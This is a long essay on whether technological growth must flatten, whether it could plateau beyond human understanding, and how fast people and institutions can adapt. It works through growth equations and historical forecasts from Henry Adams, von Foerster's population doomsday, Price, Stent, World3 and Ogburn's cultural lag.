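# Whether technological growth will level off beyond human understanding, and how fast people can adapt to it

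## Three claims about how technological growth ends

The technological singularity is a proposed period in which intelligence beyond the human level makes progress very fast and hard for people to foresee. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings of the term in the literature. The main ones are accelerating change, an intelligence explosion and a horizon past which forecasting fails. Another is infinite progress in a finite time, which has few defenders, if any, even though the name suggests something infinite.

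The most common objection to the idea of ever-faster technological growth is that no quantity grows without limit, so a steepening curve of computing power or economic output must eventually flatten or collapse. This is the flattening claim. Many defenders of the idea accept it but reply with the height claim, that growth may level off far above anything humans can understand. The adaptation claim is that people and institutions can absorb change only at a limited rate, so fast growth could do harm wherever it ended.

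The claim that growth will flatten is close to simple arithmetic for anything made of matter. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky considers an economy that grows 2% a year, doubling about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. The galaxy probably holds fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could have travelled beyond it by then, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. Energy use would reach a limit sooner. If it kept growing on Earth, the waste heat would boil water at the planet's surface in a little over 400 years, whatever the fuel, according to Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date*. Sandberg points out that settling space would delay the limits only briefly, because the volume that travellers can reach grows at most with the cube of the time elapsed, and exponential growth eventually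 exceeds that.

Sandberg finds it less obvious that knowledge, culture or "pure value" has an upper limit. Some of Karnofsky's readers objected that creativity might keep raising the quality of life without using more material, and Karnofsky replied in a follow-up, *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. Even where the claim that growth will flatten is safe, it doesn't give a useful date. Eight thousand years is a generous allowance, and an economy that doubled every year would reach the same limit within about 250 years.

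The height claim is a conditional. If growth levels off, it may do so beyond human understanding. That "may" is enough to block the inference from "growth must end" to "growth must end soon, at a level we would recognise", and it is not enough to show that a very high plateau is likely. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, goes further and argues that known physical law permits technologies that would change the human condition fundamentally. (Bostrom keeps the word "plateau" for a levelling off below that point. Here it covers a levelling off at any height.)

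Each of the three claims can be true without the others. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander gives the example of the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine and stopped at about 3,500 km/h. Engineers understand that plateau, and hardly anyone had to change their life to keep up, so growth can level off within human understanding and without straining people's ability to adapt. The claim that a plateau would lie beyond human understanding could be true even if knowledge has no ceiling, since it concerns only where a plateau would be if there were one. A climb beyond human understanding that took ten thousand years might put little strain on any single generation. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk drawing on joint work with Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades. His argument is based on how innovations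 spread and doesn't require a superhuman plateau.

### The growth equations

In exponential growth, the speed at which a quantity grows is proportional to the quantity itself:

dN/dt = rN

N is the quantity, t is time, dN/dt is the speed of growth, and r is the growth rate, which is constant. If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, r is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, and the quantity after t years is 2ᵗ. It reaches 1,024 after ten years and a little over a million after twenty.

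Pierre Verhulst was the first to publish the logistic equation, which adds a brake:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

K is the ceiling, which biologists call the carrying capacity, the largest population that an environment can sustain indefinitely. The bracket is the share of the ceiling still unused. While N is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential, but as N nears K, both the bracket and growth shrink towards zero. The calculus textbook from OpenStax also covers a population that starts above K, which makes the bracket negative, so the population declines towards the ceiling. Growth in absolute terms is fastest at half the ceiling, the inflection point. The S-shaped path is called a logistic curve, or sigmoid.

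Hyperbolic growth has an accelerator where the logistic curve has a brake:

dN/dt = kN²

Here the proportional growth rate is kN, which rises with N. The solution is N = 1/(k(T − t)), where T = 1/(kN₀) and N₀ is the starting value. The formula reaches infinity at time T. A quantity that starts at 1 with k = 0.69 initially grows at the same rate as the one that doubles yearly. It takes 0.72 years to reach 2, then 0.36 years to reach 4, then 0.18 years to reach 8. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 1.44 years. Equations of this type arise when two quantities increase each other, as in models where more people produce more inventions and more inventions feed more people. Sandberg interprets the infinity as a sign that the model no longer applies and that something outside it, a shortage or a change of regime, takes over near that date. On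 that reading, a hyperbolic curve can fit the past well without being a forecast of infinite growth.

None of these equations produces a fall from a peak, the "cliff" in some versions of the objection. For that, the brake has to act late. Meadows, Randers and Meadows, who wrote *The Limits to Growth* and its later updates, trace every overshoot to rapid growth, a limit, and a delay or mistake in responding to the limit. Resilience's *Facing the Limits to Growth* gives the example of someone who turns the hot tap too far in the shower and is scalded some seconds later. The logistic equation has no such delay, because the bracket always contains the present value of N. Suppose instead that the quantity that doubles every year grows without a brake towards a sustainable level of 100, and that people notice the limit only on reaching it and need a year to respond. By then the quantity is at 200,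 and it has to come down. How far it falls depends on the damage done in the meantime, which no growth equation includes.

### One quantity under two ceilings

Now let the same quantity, starting at 1 and at first doubling yearly, grow logistically under a ceiling of 100, and compare it with a twin under a ceiling of 1,000,000. With a starting value of 1, the logistic equation has the solution N = K/(1 + (K − 1)e^(−rt)), which gives these values:

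| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.88 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.48 | 8.00 |
| 5 | 32 | 24.4 | 32.0 |
| 7 | 128 | 56.4 | 128.0 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91.2 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 100.0 | about 512,000 |

The inflection, when growth begins to slow, comes after ln(K − 1)/r years, which is about 6.6 years under the low ceiling and about 19.9 under the high one. A ceiling 10,000 times higher delays the inflection by only about 13 years, because slightly more than 13 doublings multiply a quantity by 10,000. A forecast that is badly wrong about the height of the ceiling may therefore be only moderately wrong about the date of the inflection. But if the height is estimated from that date, a small error in the date produces an enormous error in the height.

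Early measurements help little in choosing between the two. At the start, the low ceiling slows growth by 1% and the high ceiling slows it by 0.0001%. After one year the quantities differ by 1%, less than the error in most economic or technical statistics. After three years the gap is about 6.5%, but an observer who did not know r could attribute much of that to a slightly lower growth rate. The low ceiling is detectable by year five, a year and a half before the turn. But someone who has ruled out a ceiling of 100 in year seven still knows almost nothing about whether the real one is a million, a billion or absent, because a ceiling of a million has by then reduced the quantity by only about one part in 8,000.

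A logistic curve has three free parameters, so three exact readings would be enough to determine its ceiling. Stuart Armstrong, in *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* (2021), argues that noise in the readings is the lesser difficulty. The greater one is that a real process may not slow down in the way the bracketed term in Verhulst's equation prescribes. Armstrong replaced that term with other braking terms, some weaker at first, some stronger, and one that took effect only late. He matched all the curves at the start, but they ended up far apart. If one cause slows the early growth and an unrelated cause slows the late growth, the early data hold no information about the ceiling. For instance, the first buyers of a new product may be quite unlike the last.

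Information from outside the curve can sometimes help predict where growth will level off. An epidemic cannot infect more people than there are, so epidemiologists have an upper bound on K, the level at which the curve flattens, before the first case. Nobody has a comparable bound for technology. Alexander's essay accepts that all exponentials flatten eventually but treats this fact as nearly useless for prediction, because forecasters have so often placed the bend at the time of their own forecast.

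### Which kind of change people have to adapt to

A logistic curve grows fastest at its inflection point, where N is K/2 and the factor (1 − N/K) is one half, so its peak speed is rK/4. That is about 17 units a year for the low ceiling and about 173,000 for the high one. Measured in units, peak growth is therefore 10,000 times as fast with the high ceiling.

A higher ceiling does not raise the maximum proportional growth rate. Proportional growth is r(1 − N/K), which never exceeds r under either ceiling, so a quantity that starts by doubling every year never more than doubles in a year. Both curves also take 6.3 years to rise from a tenth of their ceiling to nine tenths. The higher ceiling only extends the period of near-doubling from a few years to most of two decades.

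Whether a high plateau strains people therefore depends on what they have to keep up with. A firm that replaces its machines whenever new ones are twice as good faces proportional change, so year fifteen is much like year three. A doctor who must read every new finding, or a regulator who must examine every new product, faces the absolute amount of change and is overwhelmed long before the plateau. Most people are probably somewhere between the two. The proportional view is reassuring only for curves with a fixed r. Under hyperbolic growth the proportional rate also rises, so the firm has trouble keeping up too.

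MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) worry about a rise in r itself. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they think AI could drive a century of technological progress in under a decade. They imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 running at ten times the speed, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. They see a problem because human thought, learning and conversation do not speed up, and neither do many institutional timetables. If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course, only sooner. They compare the uneven speedup to a century of ordinary technical change in which everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. This argument does not depend on the ceiling, because a tenfold rise in r would be equally hard on people whether the curve levelled off at 100 or at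 a million, at least until the lower curve began to bend.

### What "beyond understanding" can mean

The height claim depends on what "comprehend" means. It can mean to predict something, to follow an explanation of it, or to grasp it intuitively, and people often have one of these abilities without the others. An angler with a tide table can predict high water to the minute without knowing why there are tides. A driver can follow a mechanic's explanation of why the engine failed, even if they could never have predicted the failure. A cyclist knows by feel how to stay upright in a bend but usually cannot explain it.

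The distant future can be easier to predict than the near future. Bostrom gives the example of a traveller whose position is unpredictable an hour into her journey, but who will predictably have arrived after five hours. Similarly, people might foresee some features of a final technological plateau, such as that nothing moves faster than light, even if the decades before it lie past their prediction horizon, the date beyond which they cannot usefully forecast.

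A plateau that is only beyond intuition would matter less, since much of today's technology already is. Nobody can picture the billions of transistors in a phone. A plateau whose workings no human could follow, even with a patient explanation, would be new. Writers who call the far future "incomprehensible" do not always specify which sense they mean, although evidence for the weaker sense does not support the stronger one.

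### Technology has no unit

In the worked example, N was "a quantity", but there is no agreed quantity for N to represent when the subject is technology as a whole. Bostrom defines technology broadly, as the sum of useful information that people pass on through culture, which includes language and double-entry bookkeeping as well as tractors. This definition is reasonable, but no instrument measures that sum.

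Individual technologies can be measured, and their rates of improvement vary widely. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) sorted nearly all US patents into 1,757 domains and estimated how fast performance improves in each. The slowest, mechanical skin treatment for hair and wrinkles, improves by 1.9% a year, so its performance would take about 37 years to double. The fastest, the management of client-server networks, improves by 228.8% a year. There is no obvious way to average the two. Researchers had long performance records for only about 30 domains, which cover less than 15% of patents, so Singh and colleagues inferred the other rates from how central each domain's patents are in the network of patent citations.

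Every curve in the debate uses a stand-in for technological growth, and the choice of stand-in affects the result. Ray Kurzweil's forecasts of a singularity rest on fields such as computing, where performance doubles every couple of years. Bostrom suggests that economic growth would be a fairer index, since it weights each innovation by its economic importance, and the world economy has taken about 20 years to double. Counting inventions is no more reliable. Karnofsky notes that Isaac Asimov's chronology of science and discovery starts in 4 million BC but gives 553 of its 654 pages to the time after 1500, and he concedes that such books may favour the recent past. Bostrom cites the historian Vaclav Smil, who considers the 1880s the most innovative decade in history.

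Whether a curve flattens can depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose a machine does 90% of its jobs correctly, later 99%, and later still 99.9%. Its success rate levels off near 100%, but its number of successes per failure rises from 9 to 99 to 999 and has no upper limit. A buyer who cares about the failures would say that the machine is still improving as fast as it ever did. For every logistic curve with current level N and ceiling K, the part of the ceiling already reached divided by the part that remains, N/(K − N), grows exponentially without limit.

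## Early growth curves and the ends predicted for them, 1904 to 1972

The American historian Henry Adams measured technological growth by the power the world got from coal. In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his autobiography dated 1904, he estimated that this power had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, or six times in all. By modern estimates, coal tonnage grew about sixteenfold, which accounts for four of the doublings. The other two came from better engines, which Adams thought drew three or four times as much power from each ton. He checked the rate against ocean steamers. A passenger in 1905 could hire the use of 30,000 horsepower for a small sum, and halving that figure every ten years gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which was accurate enough for his purposes.

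Adams considered several ways the acceleration might end. If the human mind behaved like an explosive, it would soon settle into a new equilibrium, and if it behaved like a plant, it would reach its "limits of growth". Yet he also expected Americans of the year 2000 to control unlimited power and to think in complexities that no earlier mind could imagine. He thought the average mind could already no longer follow science by 1850. He concluded that the mind had kept up for five or ten thousand years and nothing proved that it would now fail, "but it would need to jump." His 1904 chapter thus contains claims about whether growth will level off, how high it will go and whether people can adapt, though he argues for none of them at length.

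His rate did not last. Doubling every ten years would have multiplied coal power by 1,024 between 1900 and 2000. Tonnage grew about sixfold, and better boilers and turbines perhaps multiplied the power from each ton by five, for a total increase of roughly thirtyfold.

### Phases that shrink by square roots

Adams soon tried to put a date on the end. He finished "The Rule of Phase Applied to History" on 1 January 1909, and his brother Brooks published it after his death in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. In it Adams borrowed the idea of a phase from physical chemistry, where water turns abruptly into steam. He supposed that human thought also passes through phases and moves in each one at the square of its previous speed, so each phase lasts the square root of the number of years the last one took. He took the "Mechanical Phase", the age of Galileo and Newton, to have run for 300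 years from 1600, so by his rule the religious phase before it lasted 90,000 years. He also considered a Mechanical Phase that lasted a century longer. For that case he gives only the final date, and the other entries in the last column follow from his rule.

| Phase | If the Mechanical Phase lasts 300 years | If it lasts 400 years |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | 1600 to 1900 | 1600 to 2000 |
| Electric | about 17 years, to 1917 | 20 years, to 2020 |
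| Ethereal | about 4 years, to 1921 | about 4½ years, to about 2025 |

Adams predicted that thought would reach the limit of its possibilities at the end of the Ethereal Phase. It might then stay on a plateau indefinitely, in the stationary period that the economist John Stuart Mill had foreseen. Or it might go on to master the forces inside the atom, with results as surprising as the change from worm to butterfly.

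Adams said that he had chosen the rule as an illustration and that physicists would have to supply a better one. Even as an illustration it has a serious flaw, because its result depends on the unit of time. Three hundred years is also 30 decades, and the square root of 30 is about 5.5, so a historian counting in decades would have ended the Electric Phase around 1955. One counting in months would take the square root of 3,600, get 60 months, and end it in 1905. The rule also doesn't lead to a final date. Adams put the limit of thought in 1921 only because he stopped the series there, after the phase of four years. The next phases would last about two years, then 1.4, then 1.2, approaching one year without ever falling below it. Infinitely many such phases would take infinitely long, whereas a hyperbola doubles infinitely many times in a finite time.

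Adams's remarks on comprehension have held up better. He wrote that an ordinary person in 1850 could understand Davy or Darwin, but could not understand what James Clerk Maxwell meant by his theory of electromagnetism. Ordinary people lost the ability to follow such explanations long before any plateau in growth.

### A doomsday with a date

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, had data where Adams had an analogy. In November 1960 they published a paper in *Science* under the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this curve to them:

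N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. The estimates deviated from the curve by about 7% on average, and the curve goes to infinity late in 2026.

Von Foerster and colleagues began from the logistic equation, in which competition slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Because people can communicate and form coalitions, the researchers suggested treating humanity as a single player that gets stronger as its numbers rise, in a game against nature. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, makes the same contrast with bacteria, which multiply exponentially in ideal conditions but cannot think of ways to improve them. On von Foerster and colleagues' assumption, growth is hyperbolic, and each doubling takes about half the time left before the predicted end. The population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960. Shendruk (2026), in *Good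 news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that by the same formula it would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

The next table compares the formula with United Nations estimates, in billions of people.

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
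| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

For three decades the real population was above the curve. The follow-up papers that Umpleby lists in *Papers on World Population* include "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). In Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), the historian Alan MacEachern says population began to fall behind the curve in about 1993.

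The growth rate had begun to fall much earlier. Under the formula, proportional growth is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, so it should have been 1.5% a year in 1960, 1.9% in 1975 and 14% in 2020. In fact it peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s, fell below the formula's rate in the mid-1970s and reached about 1% by 2020. The predicted totals still looked right for nearly two decades after the mid-1970s, because the population was above the predicted level when its growth rate fell below the formula's. The growth rate is therefore a better test of a growth forecast than the total.

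Population stopped following the hyperbolic curve because people began to have fewer children. Von Foerster and colleagues had assumed that greater collective ability would always make population grow faster. For most of history it did, because better technology kept more children alive. In the twentieth century, technology also brought contraception, longer schooling and higher incomes, and parents who expected their children to survive wanted fewer of them. The economist Michael Kremer included this reversal in a 1993 model in which population growth slows above a certain income.

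When the date arrived last month, most commentators treated it as a curiosity. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen said that the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and that the original paper gave an error of plus or minus five and a half years. Even with the latest date that margin allows, and the other constants unchanged, the formula overestimates the 2020 population, putting it at about 15 billion.

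Cohen added that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing smaller families. This is true of the equation but a little unfair to the paper, which ends with a call for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold the population steady. By the paper's calculation, that meant cutting the 1960 birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family. MacEachern reports that the global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. This fall came about, in most countries, without the compulsion implied by some of the paper's suggestions, such as heavy taxes on large families. The population is still growing, partly because death rates have fallen too. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, puts the population at around 8.3 billion and notes that demographers in dozens of countries now worry about too few births.

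Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, goes further in defending von Foerster's paper. Rocha discussed it with him and describes the doomsday as tongue-in-cheek, a way of urging people to act before finite resources forced change on them. On this reading, the wider lesson is that past data cannot be used to predict a system that adapts and regulates itself. This fits the last page of von Foerster's paper well but is harder to reconcile with the confident pages before it, where he and his co-authors expected food technology to keep pace for at least three more generations and the great-great-grandchildren of 1960 to be "squeezed to death".

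A good fit is also weak evidence of why a quantity grows. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, derive the same population hyperbola from encounters between pairs of people, without assuming a coalition against nature or any inventors. Because several mechanisms produce the same curve, no one in 1960 could have worked out from it which link would break. Bellina and colleagues also show that the infinity comes from treating time and numbers as continuous. If a population changes in separate steps, it can grow explosively but is finite at every date. They also found that US patents grew faster than exponentially until about 1860 and roughly exponentially afterwards, so by that measure technology left its faster-than-exponential curve a century before population did.

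### Science approaching a ceiling

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price counted journals, papers and scientists, and reported in *Science Since Babylon* (1961) and *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that most measures of the size of science had doubled every 10 to 15 years for about three centuries. Stricter measures grew more slowly. Important discoveries doubled about every 20 years, known chemical compounds about every 15, and the literature of some specialities every 10.

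One consequence is that, at any given time, most of the scientists who have ever lived are still alive. If the number of scientists doubles every 15 years and a career lasts 45, the number doubles three times during a career, and seven of every eight scientists in history are still at work. Price pointed out that this would have been just as true in 1700, since it holds at every point on an exponential curve, although people in the 1960s took it as a sign that their own age was exceptional.

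Science could not keep doubling every 10 to 15 years, because the general population was doubling only about every 50. Price calculated that another hundredfold increase would require more scientists than there were people. That increase is about 6.6 doublings, which would take 66 to 100 years, so he wrote that "scientific doomsday is therefore less than a century distant." He expected growth to follow a logistic curve instead, and guessed that science had passed the curve's midpoint in the 1940s or 1950s.

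Price described three things that might happen to a logistic curve other than leveling off at its ceiling. It might go through what he called escalation, in which a new logistic curve starts from the top of the old one. The quantity might oscillate around the ceiling, with swings that die down or grow. Or it might lose definition, meaning that what people had been counting changes so much that the count no longer means what it did.

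In 2021, Lutz Bornmann, Robin Haunschild and Rüdiger Mutz measured the growth of the literature using four large publication databases. They found that it grew 4.1% a year over the whole record, doubling every 17 years, and 5.1% a year in the most recent period, which began in 1952, doubling every 14 years. The rate held throughout that period, though it should have fallen steadily if Price's guess about the midpoint had been right. The yearly number of papers grew about fifteenfold in the 55 years after his second book.

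Spending followed Price's forecast more closely, at least in the United States. The share of American economic output spent on research and development was climbing steeply when he wrote, but the climb stopped almost at once. The share was about 2.8% in 1964, fell to a little over 2% by the late 1970s and has since risen to around 3.5%. The world's output of papers kept growing partly because other countries, above all China, built up large research systems, which looks like escalation. But there are also signs of lost definition. In 2015 Bornmann and Mutz had estimated modern growth from the references that papers cite and got 8 to 9% a year, a doubling in less than ten years. The two methods' results differ by more than many of the slowdowns a forecaster would hope to detect.

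Price thought the supply of people and money would limit the growth of science. Gunther Stent, a molecular biologist at Berkeley, argued in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969) that progress would bring about its own end. His main argument was that progress depends on people with a strong drive to master the world, which childhood insecurity helps to produce. As progress removed that insecurity, he thought, each generation raised in comfort would have less of the drive than its parents. Stent saw the beatniks and hippies of the San Francisco area as early evidence. Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock*, published a year after Stent's book, presented rapid change as a cause of distress.

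Stent had separate arguments for the arts and the sciences. Artists advance by abandoning their predecessors' rules, and when no rules are left, an audience can no longer tell a composition from noise. Some sciences, such as anatomy and geography, have a finite subject that people can finish describing, and he thought molecular biology was close to that point. Physics has no such boundary, but its results become more and more remote from anything that matters to people. He also inferred from Adams's law of acceleration that if science has a limit, it may progress fastest shortly before reaching it, so rapid progress is no evidence that the end is far off. John Horgan later took up this argument in *The End of Science* (1996). The argument is only partly right for a logistic curve, because half of the growth is still to come when growth is fastest.

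Stent was wrong about molecular biology. Researchers learned to splice genes within four years of his book and later to read whole genomes. South Korea is a counterexample to his psychological argument. It went from poverty to wealth within about two generations and now spends roughly 5% of its output on research, one of the highest shares in the world. It also has one of the world's lowest birth rates. Stent argued that growth creates the conditions that end it, and this fits the history of population much better than the history of science.

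### How World3 turns a ceiling into a cliff

Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens wrote *The Limits to Growth* in 1972 for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, officials and business people. Their computer model, World3, links population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources.

The model includes several delays, so the forces that limit growth act late. Pollutants take about 20 years to cause harm. Parents adjust family size only gradually as fewer children die. Even after births per woman decline, the population keeps growing for decades because so many people are young. In the standard run, which assumes no major change in how the world had worked up to 1970, industry uses up the richest ores and fuels first and has to put more and more of its machinery into extracting the rest. Industrial output per person peaks early in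 the twenty-first century. Food production and health services, which depend on industry, decline with it. Population keeps rising for some decades and then falls as death rates climb.

World3's numbers show why this is a fall and not a levelling off. A machine in the model lasts 14 years on average, so about 7% of industrial capital wears out each year. Producing one unit of output a year takes three units of capital. The next table gives the share of capital that the model assigns to extraction as the original stock of resources shrinks. It also gives the resulting growth, assuming for simplicity that people always reinvest a third of output.

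| Resources remaining | Capital used for extraction | Growth of industrial capital per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% or more | 5% | +3.4% |
| 50% | 10% | +2.9% |
| 40% | 20% | +1.7% |
| 30% | 50% | −1.6% |
| 20% | 70% | −3.8% |

Until only 40% of the resource stock is left, the economy seems to be following a logistic curve towards a plateau. Below that level, investment no longer replaces all the machines that wear out. The change comes quickly because industry is near its largest size and is using resources at close to its fastest rate. If people waited for growth to stop before responding, the stock would already be too low to support the capital they had built.

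Raising a limit on growth delays the end of growth by less than one might expect. In the book's example, known reserves of chromium would last 420 years at the 1970 rate of use, but 95 years if use grew by 2.6% a year. Five times the reserves would last 154 years under the same growth. When the modellers doubled the stock of resources in World3, industry grew for longer and produced enough pollution to cause the collapse. Growth still ended before 2100 when they assumed abundant energy and recycling, cut pollution per unit of output to a quarter, doubled farm yields and gave every couple effective birth control.

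Most economists were unimpressed. Robert Solow objected in 1973 that the model had no working price system, which would make scarce materials more expensive and lead users to economise, recycle or switch to something else. William Nordhaus criticised Jay Forrester's model, on which World3 built, for assumptions that nobody had checked against data. A group at the University of Sussex reran the models for *Models of Doom* (1973) and found that the collapse could be put off indefinitely if resource use and pollution control improved by a small percentage every year.

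Meadows and colleagues replied that they had tested technology, and that technical remedies take time and capital. But they had tested one-time improvements, while their critics had tested improvements that continued every year. A single fourfold improvement lets the economy double twice before it reaches the limit again. Continuing improvement keeps raising the limit, and if the limit rises as fast as the economy grows, the economy never reaches it. The disagreement is over whether people can sustain that pace, which neither side could settle by calculation.

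### Comparing World3 with the record

In a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Industrial Ecology*, Gaya Herrington compared four World3 scenarios with data on ten variables, including population, industrial output, pollution and human welfare. The data most closely matched the scenario with doubled resources, which ends in collapse, and one with very rapid technical progress, which ends in a milder decline. The scenario in which people deliberately stabilise the world matched worst. Growth stops in both of the best-fitting scenarios within about a decade or two of 2020, but Herrington concluded that the data did not show whether a collapse would follow.

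In 2023, Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters to reproduce the data up to 2022 as closely as possible, then ran it forward. The largest changes included a longer life for industrial equipment and a different delay for pollution. The model overshot and collapsed much as it had in the standard run of 1972, but most of the peaks were somewhat higher and came a few years later.

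The two studies agree that the world has broadly followed World3's rising curves. This is limited support for the model, because its scenarios differ little before about 2020. A good fit up to then cannot be used to distinguish a coming collapse from a gentle decline, just as the first few years of a logistic curve cannot be used to find its ceiling. Data from the next ten or fifteen years will therefore test the model far better than data from the last fifty. In 2012, responding to an earlier comparison by Graham Turner, Rodrigo Castro argued that it was premature to talk of imminent collapse on the basis of such agreement. Nebel and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions from the model's path after the peaks, because people would reorganise their economies during a collapse and the model keeps its relationships fixed. World industrial output had not turned down by the mid-2020s.

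### Conditions for a plateau and for a collapse

Even a correct brake can produce swings if it acts late. The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson showed this in 1948 by changing one term of the logistic equation, so that growth responds to the population as it was some time ago:

dN/dt = rN(t) × (1 − N(t − τ)/K)

The quantity's path depends on the product of its growth rate r and the delay τ. If the product is below about 0.37, the quantity rises smoothly to its ceiling. Between 0.37 and 1.57 it overshoots and settles after some swings, and above 1.57 the swings never die out. For something that at first doubles every year, a delay of up to six months still allows a smooth rise, and one of more than two years and three months causes permanent cycles. If growth is ten times as fast, people have to respond ten times as quickly for the quantity to reach its ceiling smoothly.

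This equation still doesn't produce a lasting collapse, because the ceiling, K, stays fixed and the quantity can always climb back. A collapse lasts only if the overshoot lowers the ceiling, as when a herd strips a pasture so badly that the soil washes away. Meadows, Meadows and Randers sorted the possibilities on this basis in their first update, *Beyond the Limits* (1992).

| Condition | Result |
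|---|---|
| The limit is far away, or rises as fast as the quantity | Continued growth |
| People respond to the limit at once, or stop growing for reasons of their own | Plateau |
| People respond late, and the limit is undamaged or recovers quickly | Overshoot and oscillation |
| People respond late, and the overshoot damages the limit for a long time | Overshoot and collapse |

World population seems to be heading for the plateau. Parents limited their families for their own reasons, well before any shortage of food or space forced them to, and in 2024 the United Nations expected a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Published science has so far been a case of continued growth, because new countries kept adding people and money. (In some later models of growing cities, collapse comes about differently, when the next innovation arrives too late.)

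Unlike most resources, technical knowledge such as a theorem or a recipe for steel doesn't wear out with use. A growing stock of knowledge therefore doesn't lower its own limit the way a herd does by overgrazing its pasture or a mine does by using up its ore. If nothing else interfered, one would expect it to level off and stay level. But people need energy, machines and trained colleagues to apply what they know, and all of these can run down. A sudden collapse in technology would most likely begin there, with too few people or too little power to use the knowledge still in the libraries.

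## The first accounts of a limit to human adaptation, 1922 to 1980

The American sociologist William Ogburn tried to measure how long a society takes to respond to technical change. In *Social Change* (1922) he distinguished material culture, such as factories and machines, from adaptive culture, the laws, customs and institutions through which people adjust to material culture. Material culture usually changes first, so for a while people live under rules that suited the old conditions. Ogburn called this delay cultural lag. He had written his doctoral thesis on child labour laws, according to *Sociology and Scientism*, and his main example of cultural lag also came from industry.

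Accidents were rare among farmers and craftsmen with simple tools, and the common law dealt with them well enough by making the person at fault pay. Machines and railways made accidents common, but from about 1840 the courts protected employers. An employer owed nothing if the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, had been at all careless, or had been hurt by a fellow worker's mistake. Some legislatures later weakened these defences, yet in New York in the 1900s liability insurers still paid in only one of every eight injury cases that reached them. Under a workmen's compensation law, injured workers receive money almost automatically, without a lawsuit over blame. No American state had such a law in force before 1910, but 42 of the 48 states had one by January 1922.

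Ogburn judged that the country had needed such laws since some time between 1850 and 1870 and had largely adopted them by about 1915, a lag of roughly half a century. He estimated that 300,000 men died in industrial accidents between 1870 and 1910. Earlier laws might have prevented some of these deaths, since an employer who has to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them. In those forty years the number of men in industrial jobs rose from 3.5 million to 15.5 million, doubling about every 19 years, so each year of delay left more people unprotected than the year before.

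The starting date is the weakest part of the estimate. Ogburn had no early accident statistics and inferred the need from the growth of industry. Germany adopted its scheme only in the 1880s, so his estimate includes decades when no large country had such a law to copy. Measured from 1884, the American lag is about 30 years. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* recounts that critics called the whole concept subjective. The concept stayed popular partly because social scientists could use it to take sides on public questions and still appear impartial.

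Little of the delay came from limits on how fast people can learn. Ogburn noted that the German plan had existed since 1884 and that ignorance of it did not explain American slowness. Most state legislatures met only every two years. The workers who needed the change also had to persuade a society in which most people were not at risk and the wealthy would bear much of the cost. Once a few states had acted, nearly all the others followed within a decade. Ogburn's half-century is how long Americans took to act, and they could probably have done so much sooner.

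Ogburn treated the strain on human nature as a separate question. The psychologist Floyd Allport noted in his 1924 review, *Social Change: An Analysis of Professor Ogburn's Culture Theory*, that Ogburn asked in the last part of his book whether culture had moved too fast for an unchanging human biology. Nobody at the time could measure how fast culture or human biology changed.

### Miller's overload curve

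Around 1960 the psychiatrist James G. Miller, of the University of Michigan, looked for such a limit in how fast living things handle information. Miller and his colleagues reviewed more than a thousand articles and found that researchers on nerve cells, individuals and groups had found much the same performance curve without knowing of one another's work. They measured information in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely alternatives, and three bits settle a choice among eight.

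In a chapter of Fields and Abbott's *Information Storage and Neural Control* (1963), Miller described how a system's output changes as information arrives faster. Output at first rises at the same rate as input, then levels off at what engineers call the channel capacity, and finally falls as the system becomes confused. He and his colleagues looked for this pattern at five levels.

| Level | What they tested | Capacity (bits per second) |
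|---|---|---|
| Cell | A fibre from a frog's sciatic nerve | about 4,000 |
| Organ | A rat's visual pathway | about 50 |
| Individual | Two students, pressing buttons to match arrows on a screen | about 6 |
| Group | Two teams of four, doing the same task | about 3 |
| Small institution | Men in three rooms, simulating an air-raid warning system | 3 to 4 for each chain of three men |

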